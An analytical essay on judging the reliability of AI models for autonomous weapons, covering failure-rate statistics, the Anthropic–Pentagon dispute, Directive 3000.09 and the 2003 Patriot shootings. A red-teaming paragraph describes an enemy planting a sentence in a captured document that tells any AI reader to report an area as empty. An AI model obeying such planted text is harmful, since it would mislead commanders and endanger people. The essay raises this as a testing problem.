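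A further gap comes from situations that nobody has thought to list. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that autonomous systems in war will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated. The rule of three can at least put an upper limit on how common the missing situations are. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI agents this way. If 150 conversations in a row bring up no new kind of decision, then with 95% confidence fewer than 2% of future conversations will. But if the model failed in all of those, they could add two percentage points to the failure rate in the example, which is only 0.57% without them.

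Even a perfect test record can support very different claims about a long campaign, depending on whether the AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous four-step task in which an agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempted steps. If the agent keeps its completed steps, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempted steps.

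A wrongful strike might require a combination of errors, such as a misidentified vehicle, a wrong entry in a target list and an officer who overlooks the mistake. If the wrong entry stays in the list until somebody removes it, these errors don't have to happen on the same day, and a clean test record is much weaker evidence of reliability.

### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and military test data often won't be. Fifty images from one drone flight share the same light, weather and terrain, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. For clusters of m cases with correlation ρ between cases in the same cluster, it is

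1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each flight supplies a cluster of 50 images with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 30,000 images are then equivalent to about 2,800 independent trials. By the rule of three, a test with no failures shows a failure rate below about 1 in 930 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the tester would need 324,000 images to support the stronger claim. This is a rough guide because the design effect describes the spread of an average, while the rule of three applies to a record with no failures. Such a record also can't show how failures cluster, so the tester has to get the correlation from another source. The most cautious choice is to count the 600 flights instead of the images, which raises the bound to 1 in 200.

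Allowing for clustering has changed conclusions about real systems. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests in California between 2017 and 2019. After allowing for clustering, they could no longer tell whether Waymo's cars were having fewer of these events per mile each month, as they had appeared to be. The apparent decline was slight, and the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent.

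Correlation matters again when the model is in use. Suppose a commander has two copies of the model check each other and attacks only if both identify a target. If a decoy fools each copy 30% of the time and the copies fail independently, it will fool both 9% of the time. But two copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same decoy, so the true figure could be close to 30%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates. Using two different models may help less than it seems, because Butler and Finelli found no good basis for assuming that even separately written programs fail independently.

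A fleet of drones running one model may have an acceptable average failure rate. But the drones share the model's weaknesses, so a single trick could make all of them fail in the same hour.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A low error rate can still produce many wrong attacks when real targets are rare. Suppose a model scans 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets, and it detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will find about 9.9 targets and raise about 10 false alarms, so roughly half of the objects it marks for attack will not be targets.

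The base-rate problem is familiar from medicine and computer security. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a test that catches 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. If half the population has the disease, 82% of positive results are right, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that for software that looks for hackers on a network, the false-alarm rate limits performance more than the ability to detect attacks does.

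For 99% of the model's alarms to be right in the example, its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing the model on about 300,000 harmless objects without one false alarm. A much larger share of the same model's alarms would be right against a column of tanks in open desert, where most of the large objects are targets. A developer's figures of 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms can describe its model accurately, but an officer cannot tell from them what share of the alarms will be right.

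### An enemy changes the weights on purpose

Most of these methods come from fields where the conditions don't react to the system. Rain, for example, doesn't become more common because a self-driving car handles it badly. In war the conditions do react, because an enemy who discovers that decoys fool a model will build more of them.

If deceptive cases in the earlier example rise from 1% to 10% and routine ones fall to match, the overall failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 3.3%, nearly six times as high, even though the model has not changed. If every case were deceptive, the rate would be 30%. Decoys cost money and take time to place, so that may never happen, but a commander needs to know both the average failure rate and the rate in the most difficult conditions the enemy can realistically create.

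An enemy can also make the model less reliable in a given situation by searching for inputs that make it fail. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, write that until recently hardly anyone took the possibility of such attacks on autonomous weapons seriously, and that the techniques have since matured. The title refers to an experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a school bus made a neural network label it an ostrich.

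Test results go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Bellman Language Models* warns that when the mix of tasks changes, the count of clean trials has to start again. A tester who has measured each situation separately can reweight the results without new tests, as long as the enemy hasn't invented a new situation. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), addresses this by requiring confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries", and a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

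To use a model safely, a commander needs a list of the conditions in which it fails, but the list should perhaps also be kept secret because it would be just as useful to the enemy. A developer that publishes its model's failure modes in detail may make those conditions more common, since the enemy can try to create them.

### Reliable enough for what

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table by Musa that sets rates on this basis. If a failure costs about $1,000, one every six weeks of operation is acceptable. If it kills one or two people, the target is one in 114 years, and if it kills hundreds, one in 114,000 years. The last figure matches the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* attributes to the US aviation regulator.

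The benefit of success matters too. Let B be the benefit of a correct action and C the cost of a failure. Using the model is better than doing nothing if

(1 − p) × B > p × C

If a failure does 100 times as much harm as a success does good, the model has to fail less than about 1% of the time, so a model that fails 0.57% of the time is reliable enough. If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm, the limit is about 0.01%, and the same model fails about 57 times too often. The stakes in Michael's example of a missile in space favour using the model, because a false shot would waste an interceptor, while holding fire could lead to the loss of a city.

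When some failures are much worse than others, a measure of reliability needs to weight each by its severity, because an average can hide the most serious ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score for this reason. Otherwise, a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get an excellent score.

Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. Usually a human crew or an older system already does the job, and it makes mistakes as well. Guidance from the department's operational test office, DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, includes a "baseline evaluation when appropriate" among the features of a realistic test. The comparison has to use the same mix of situations for both, as another invented example shows:

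| | Model's failure rate | Human crew's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine conditions | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Jammed conditions | 2% | 1.5% |
| Deceptive conditions | 30% | 5% |
| Overall, if 1% of cases are deceptive | 0.57% | 1.0% |
| Overall, if 10% of cases are deceptive | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The model makes fewer mistakes than the crew only while deceptive cases are less than about 2.7% of the total, so an enemy wouldn't have to do much to reverse the ranking. The best arrangement in this example is to use the model in routine conditions and the crew in the others, which would bring the overall error rate down to about 0.28%. That works only if somebody can tell which conditions apply, and deception is meant to make difficult cases look routine.

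Whether a model is reliable enough depends partly on facts about its use, including how much harm a failure would do, how much benefit the model would bring and how well whoever it replaces performs. When Amodei wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, he was judging what losses are acceptable as well as how often the models fail. Anthropic could know every p(s) exactly and still not know how often a tired crew fires on the wrong vehicle, or what a commander loses by holding fire. The department is better placed to find out both, but if it has to guess p(s), its judgement of whether the model is reliable enough will also be a guess. How much a civilian's death should count is a moral question that neither side can settle by testing.

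## How a developer judges its own model

When CBS News asked Amodei whether Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon, he answered "We don't". He claimed only that the company was a good judge of what its own models can do reliably. In the failure-rate formula, this is a claim to know p(s), how often Claude fails in each kind of situation. A developer learns this by testing the model, studying how it was trained and how it works inside, and watching people use it, but each of these sources has gaps for military tasks.

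### From training to the system card

Developers start with capability tests, sets of tasks with known answers that they run on a model during and after training. Some weaknesses these tests expose have little to do with the subject of the task. If a model gives three different answers when a tester shows it the same photograph ten times, or reports 99% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, an officer should expect similar trouble with drone footage.

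A developer can find such weaknesses with public material, but it can't use that material to test how well the model reads images from a secret sensor, or whether the model correctly applies rules of engagement (orders on when troops may open fire) that the developer has never seen. Some Anthropic staff have Top Secret clearances and can see classified material, but only what the department chooses to show them.

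In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic said it had built these models using direct feedback from government customers and had put them through "the same rigorous safety testing" as every other Claude model. This is reassuring about dangers that all customers share, but tests also used for commercial chatbots are unlikely to measure whether a model can tell a decoy missile launcher from a real one.

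The next step is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the model fail. Testers pick a kind of failure, write inputs that might cause it, and vary the ones that come close. The developer then retrains the model to resist the attacks that worked, and the testers try again.

Some of this carries over to war. For example, an enemy might plant a sentence in a document it expects to be captured, telling any AI model that reads it to report the area as empty. The same trick works with a web page, so a developer can test for it without classified information. But red-teaming is better at finding failures than at measuring how often they will happen. If testers make a model fail in 3 of 200 attempts, the 1.5% rate depends on how skilled they were, and a hostile state with captured equipment and a year to prepare could succeed much more often.

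The developer has its clearest advantage in studying the training data and the model's internal workings, which nobody else can do without the data and the weights. For example, it can search the training data for infrared images of a particular vehicle. If it finds very few, it has reason to expect the model to make mistakes with such images, though it still has to run tests to learn how many.

A developer can also train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity for signs of a particular state, such as doubt. A probe that detected doubt behind a confident answer would be very useful in targeting. But Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its D.C. Circuit case, says that the company cannot operate probes or any other monitoring once Claude is running on the department's systems. The department would have to run the probes itself.

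A developer can also learn from how commercial customers use its model. It sees which tasks they give the model, including ones that no tester thought of, and some of the model's mistakes. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it knows only what its customers there choose to tell it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers.

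The praise helped Anthropic show that the department had been a satisfied customer, but it doesn't support the company's claim to know how Claude fails in military use, because it contains no information about failures. Anthropic heard about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and could fix the problem, which is how the process should work.

A developer that cannot see prompts has to ask questions to find out how its model performs in combat. But in his memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation, Michael counted an executive's question about one operation against the company. The court pointed out that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Other suppliers may now be slower to ask how their models perform.

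When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report called a system card, which covers the tests it ran, the weaknesses it found and the safeguards it added. The developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out. Because the card has to serve hospitals and software companies as well as armies, it rarely gives a failure rate for a specific military task, but a military buyer can use it as a list of weaknesses to look for.

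A system card also describes the model alone. In a weapon, the model would depend on a camera or radar, a contractor's instructions, and software that turns its answers into actions. A model that identifies vehicles well in sharp images may do badly with a cheap camera. The developer can judge the model, but whoever builds the weapon has to test the whole system.

### The evidence that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons

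Anthropic made its case to the department in emails and meetings, and to the public through Amodei. In court, it did so through its briefs and sworn declarations from executives, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The California court's account of the emails and declarations gives no failure rate and describes no test of Claude in a weapon, real or simulated. Anthropic's account of the negotiations in its appeal brief and Amodei's statement of 26 February also contain no failure rate or description of such a test.

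According to the court, Amodei told the department that Anthropic based its judgement on Claude's "training and testing", but the court does not say which tests. The passage the court quotes from his email of 15 January mentions "failure modes" without giving an example. The full email may contain more, since the court calls it a detailed explanation of the proposed guardrails.

A more general reason, according to the declarations, is that large language models can give answers that differ from what their trainers wanted or repeat mistaken judgements in the training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. Amodei similarly told CBS News that the models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved and are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

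All this is plausible, but it applies to any large language model and doesn't show how often Claude would pick the wrong target. If unpredictability alone ruled out a use, Anthropic should also have had doubts about uses it allowed. The department's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations, in which a model might carry out many steps without a person directing each one.

The difference must lie mostly in the stakes. Anthropic argued in its brief that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare "given the stakes for human life" if an error contributed to the death of American service members or civilians. This is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate. But an officer understands the harm a failure could do at least as well as a software company does, so it is not a reason to give the developer's opinion special weight.

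How much the missing failure rate matters depends on who has to prove what. Engineers normally keep a safety-critical system out of service until someone shows that it is reliable enough. By that standard, Anthropic needed to say only that no one had shown Claude to be reliable enough to fire weapons on its own, which seems to be true. But "nowhere near reliable enough" is a stronger claim, because saying how far the model falls short requires at least a rough measurement.

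Such a measurement need not have been expensive. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, but showing that it fails more often than that can take very few. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 100 trials would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 20,000. Two mistakes in the first hundred fair test cases would therefore be strong evidence that the model misses the target. The cases would have to be typical ones, since a tester who picks the hundred hardest images proves much less. Anthropic could have run a test like this on public images of military vehicles, and if Claude is as far from reliable as Amodei said, the result would have been hard to dispute.

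The public evidence does not show whether the weapons limit rests on measurement or on general caution. There is good reason not to publish such results, because an enemy could learn from them. Anthropic may also have told the department more in private than either side has released.

The claim also covers other companies' models. Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems" were not reliable enough, and Anthropic (2026) repeated the point the next day about "today's frontier AI models". The company can study Claude's training data and internal workings but has no such access to ChatGPT or Gemini, so it judges those models as a well-informed competitor.

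Such a judgement also goes out of date. Amodei told CBS News in February 2026 that the computation going into AI models doubles every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April. A developer that bases a limit on reliability should test again with each new model, but the ban on lethal autonomous warfare had been in the department's usage policy from the beginning.

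Other limits did change, though apparently not because of new tests. In a podcast transcript published by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael says the contract he inherited contained 25 pages of restrictions, including on battlefield management and missile defence. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. If those had rested on poor test results, the company could have cited better results when it dropped them, but the court's account does not mention any. Some of the old limits probably reflected general caution or worries about misuse, so Anthropic could concede them without learning anything new about Claude.

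### The offer of a sandbox

Anthropic proposed a way to get the missing evidence. Amodei told CBS News that the company had offered to do joint research to make the systems more reliable, and to help the department prototype autonomous weapons "in a sandbox", a closed setting where mistakes hurt nobody. He said officials were not interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning". The department does not appear to have given its own account of the offer.

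One of Michael's scenarios would have suited a sandbox well. He asked Anthropic to imagine a drone swarm approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, with AI telling real drones from decoys and aiming a laser at the real ones. By his account, Anthropic's representatives said they thought they could work on that. Michael thought this showed they were out of touch, because a commander under attack cannot wait while a supplier works on the problem.

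Peacetime tests, though, could have answered the scenario's question about reliability. The department could have flown a few hundred drones and decoys at an empty base, and Anthropic's engineers could have counted Claude's errors on each and looked for the cause. The results would have quantified Anthropic's doubts or shown that they were exaggerated for this task. The department would have learned how well Claude worked with the department's sensors, and Anthropic could have learned about failures that its commercial testing would not have found.

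The offer is also some evidence of good faith, because a company determined to keep Claude out of weapons regardless of the facts would be taking a risk by proposing a test that Claude might pass. But with no agreed pass mark, Anthropic could have run the trials with the department and still refused at the end, so the department had reason to want a pass mark settled first.

### What other developers said

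At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company would push for the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Fortune, 2026, citing Axios). OpenAI's own deal the next day had red lines matching both of Anthropic's, and OpenAI said its contract gave "better guarantees" than Anthropic's original one, according to Deseret News.

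OpenAI therefore agreed, at least as a principle, that its models should not direct weapons on their own. But it publicly defended the deal by citing contract terms and cloud hosting, and did not publish a figure for how often its models misidentify a target. Two leading developers have set the same limit, which suggests that people who build these models share the worry, but their agreement gives the department no more measurable evidence than Anthropic's word did.

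No developer seems to have published the opposite judgement, that its model is reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. Google and xAI accepted terms allowing any lawful operational use, but a company can sign such a contract without believing that its model will do every lawful task well. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also backed Anthropic in court, but they were supporting its request to suspend the designation, so this is only weak evidence of what they think about the models' reliability.

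### Checking a developer's predictions

The best check on a developer's judgement would be to compare its predictions about its model's failures with what later happened in use. Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. No such comparison seems to have been published for frontier models in military service, and Anthropic could not have made one for Claude Gov, because it sees neither the prompts nor the results. The tests that the department and the cloud providers run on each new model could serve as a partial check. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in them is limited to responding to the department's feedback and requests. It therefore learns how its predictions turned out only if the department chooses to tell it, and has had little chance to check whether its judgement of Claude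 is good.

### Reasons to overstate or understate reliability

Even a developer that knows its model well may overstate the model's reliability in order to sell it. A company that admits to a weakness may lose a contract to a competitor that has not looked for the same weakness. Hegseth's order to put new models into service within 30 days of release makes this problem worse, because a supplier that asks for more time to test will look slow.

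Reputation can push the other way. According to Pirate Wires, Michael accused Anthropic of leaking details of the negotiations for the purpose of "recruiting OpenAI's researchers" and "winning the consumer who's anti-Trump". He was not a neutral witness, but Anthropic's stance did win support from employees at competing AI companies, who had signed open letters by the day of the deadline, Fortune reported.

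Anthropic's policy aims are another possible source of bias. The company campaigns for AI safety laws, and in January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on subjects including autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had then announced that Claude was fit to run such weapons, it would have weakened its argument for regulating them.

A developer and a commander also stand to gain and lose different things. If an autonomous weapon works, the army gets most of the benefit and the developer earns some revenue. If the weapon kills a family by mistake, the developer will get bad publicity and may be sued. Even if it is honest about its model, a developer that weighs these outcomes will demand a lower failure rate than a commander who expects to lose soldiers without the weapon.

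The revenue Anthropic risked by refusing suggests that it was sincere, though a sincere company can still be wrong about its model. Anthropic later said it could lose billions of dollars, which is a lot to give up for easier recruiting. Amodei also wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it may well be willing to put policy ahead of sales. But hours after the designation he told CBS News that its impact would be "fairly small" and that the company would be "fine", so Anthropic may not have expected to lose so much when it refused.

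The pressure to overstate reliability is probably greatest for the undisputed uses, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The department wanted them and Anthropic was paid for them, so neither had much reason to ask for a failure rate. Amodei's evidence that they were going well was that admirals, generals and combatant commanders had told him the technology had revolutionised what they could do. If Claude marks the wrong building during target identification and a tired officer approves the strike, the people inside are in as much danger as they would be from an autonomous weapon.

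## How armed forces and governments judge a model

Directive 3000.09 sets out the US military's procedure for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is fit to use. It dates from 2012, before any large language model existed, and the department last revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, so the 2023 text was in force when Anthropic and the department fell out.

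### From design to approval

Suppose a contractor proposes a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. Engineers first check that its hardware and software meet the design requirements and can withstand a cyberattack. Developmental testing then shows whether the drone meets its specification. In operational testing, troops use it in realistic conditions, which include countermeasures an enemy might try.

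The directive requires these checks to give "sufficient confidence" that the drone will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the drone can't, it has to break off the attack or ask an operator. Testers also have to look for behaviour that nobody designed.

Senior officials review the drone twice, and all three reviewers have to approve it each time.

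| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that controls, training and doctrine allow it |
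| Reliability | Test plans exist, and their standard fits the harm a mistaken attack could do | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | The design makes failures rare and limits the damage | Programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and someone monitors the system in use |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

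Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would be one of the three officials deciding whether an autonomous weapon built on Claude could enter development. The directive also has him oversee the standards for developmental testing and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Giving this work to the department's chief technologist makes sense, but it means the official who pressed Anthropic to drop its weapons limit would also help decide whether the model was good enough. The other two reviewers are a partial safeguard, though all three answer to the same secretary. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, since it was judging a product it sells.

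The directive sets no maximum failure rate. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, but the public knows little about what failure rates the department accepts, just as the department knew little about what Amodei would accept. Outsiders can't infer the department's standard from past decisions either. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through senior review.

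### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles, or drones deployed on operations, as long as they target objects and not people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the incoming attack must also be too fast or too large for people to handle one target at a time.

Michael's example of a laser defending a thousand sleeping soldiers from a drone swarm would still have to pass its tests, but it would probably qualify for the exemption if an operator could stop it. The department's own rules therefore treat that task as less worrying than an attack drone searching a city, whereas Anthropic's limit covered the whole category.

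The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover testing, so a weapon that skips the three approvals is still supposed to go through verification and realistic trials. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and conduct its reviews openly. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

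Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The phrase doesn't appear in the 2023 text, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the earlier version did not require a human in the loop.

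### Applying weapons rules to a general model

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If Claude ranks buildings for an analyst and an officer sends the chosen coordinates to a bomber, the analyst's software may not count as part of a weapon system. If a contractor installs the same model in a missile launcher to rank targets for its operator, the launcher counts as semi-autonomous and the model needs testing, although a wrong answer could kill the same people in either case.

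According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. The directive excludes cyber weapons, even fully autonomous ones. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, so neither that policy nor the directive, the department's main policy on autonomy, required a person to decide on each cyberattack.

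A contractor who put a large language model in an autonomous weapon would have trouble meeting several of the requirements. For example, testers must show before fielding that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. If the model were Claude, the contractor could fix some faults by changing the instructions or the surrounding software, but probably not a tendency to mistake one vehicle for another. Fixing that might require a new model from Anthropic.

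The directive also calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The government has conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This concession helped Anthropic in court, but the term "black box" suggests that military staff would struggle to explain Claude as the directive expects.

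Changing models is even harder. If a weapon's algorithms change enough to fall outside its earlier approval, it needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. Michael says the leading AI model changes every month, so a weapon that always used the leading model could need two senior reviews a month, unless the reviewers decided that each new language model was similar enough to the last to be covered by the earlier approval.

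The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term permits any use the law doesn't forbid. The two are compatible if each command defines and tests its own use before relying on the model. The contract then determines what the department may do with Claude, but testers still have to establish which of those uses Claude handles well enough. If commanders treat permission as proof of fitness, nobody will do that testing.

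### The checks on Claude

The department vetted Anthropic for its facility clearance and also examined the company's models before the dispute. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorised Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified work in the cloud. The record shows that the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

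These checks mostly covered security, such as whether a foreign spy could steal the data or tamper with the software. They would not have shown how often Claude mistakes a school for a barracks. The behavioural tests that the department and its cloud providers ran on each new model came closer to measuring such errors, because they compared the model's answers with people's. That is the right kind of test, but the court's account includes no results or pass mark.

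The June memorandum suggests that the department still lacked a common method for these tests after the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. It gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard ways of testing AI for national security, and called for a plan that included an AI test range. It defined reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves each tester to choose the conditions.

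### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The department had already seen in combat what can happen when testers know about a weakness and operators don't allow for it. Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and shoot down aircraft and missiles with little help from its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar.

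Patriot classifies objects partly by how they move, and it misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the criteria for radar-homing missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably broken. The battery also lacked its normal communications links, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

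People in the military knew about some of these weaknesses before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Department, reported in its review of Patriot that the friend-or-foe identification system had performed badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also exposed the misclassification problem, but that the Army had not adequately addressed it in the software or the training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

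The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near up to 60 Patriot units, which the panel estimated gave millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. With two million such chances, a failure rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes on average.

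The Patriot case suggests that armed forces can't be relied on to know the operational profile. The Army had better information than Patriot's manufacturer about how many allied aircraft would be flying, but its crews still used the system as if most fast-moving objects would be hostile. More caution from the manufacturer might not have helped, because testers had already found the weakness. The Army needed someone with the authority to change the software, the training or the firing rules once the test results came in.

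Human control did not prevent the shootings either. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they relied on the machine's classification. In the second shooting, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators switched their launchers from standby to ready after a false missile track appeared, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. An officer with a minute to approve a language model's chosen target would be in much the same position as the first crew, with the added difficulty that the model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

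The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the Patriot system's major actions. Yet under the 2023 directive, a supervised Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would be exempt from senior review. The exemption is reasonable because the battery may have only seconds to protect the people on the base. But the exemption also makes thorough testing more important.

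### Fewer testers and less time

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks the department's weapons testing. The armed services mostly run their own trials, and DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and gives a second opinion on the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)).

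The size of the cut to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, depends on who counts as staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports 94 employees before and 45 after, including service members. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, gives 126 authorised civilian posts before and 30 after. The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173. On those figures, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. Hegseth's order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025).

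A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, and that some remaining staff had taken on programmes in areas of warfare they did not know well. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)). Congress had told DOT&E to report within 60 days of a spending law on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had not done so, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

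Having fewer overseers does not necessarily make weapons worse. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still do the testing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have reason to do so because their own troops suffer when a weapon fails, but the Army had the same incentive before 2003.

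DOT&E has the least oversight of new technology that the department buys quickly. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of a fast-track route for prototypes and new weapons. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, which is outside its formal mandate. A language model for analysts would be even less likely to make the list, because DOT&E oversees programmes above certain costs and others that officials designate, and Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million.

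Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum added to the pressure by setting the 30-day target and creating a board to remove barriers to AI, with authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The board cannot waive DOT&E's basic duties, which are in a statute, but it can waive Directive 3000.09 and most of the detailed rules on testing, which are department policy. The 30-day target is achievable for a model that drafts emails, but for one that identifies targets, 30 days is hardly enough to collect realistic, correctly labelled images, let alone test the model on them and investigate its mistakes.

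In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO also surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the tools in operations. That is a good sign if anything, since teams are meant to find them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, which is more worrying because a model can become less reliable as the enemy adapts. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

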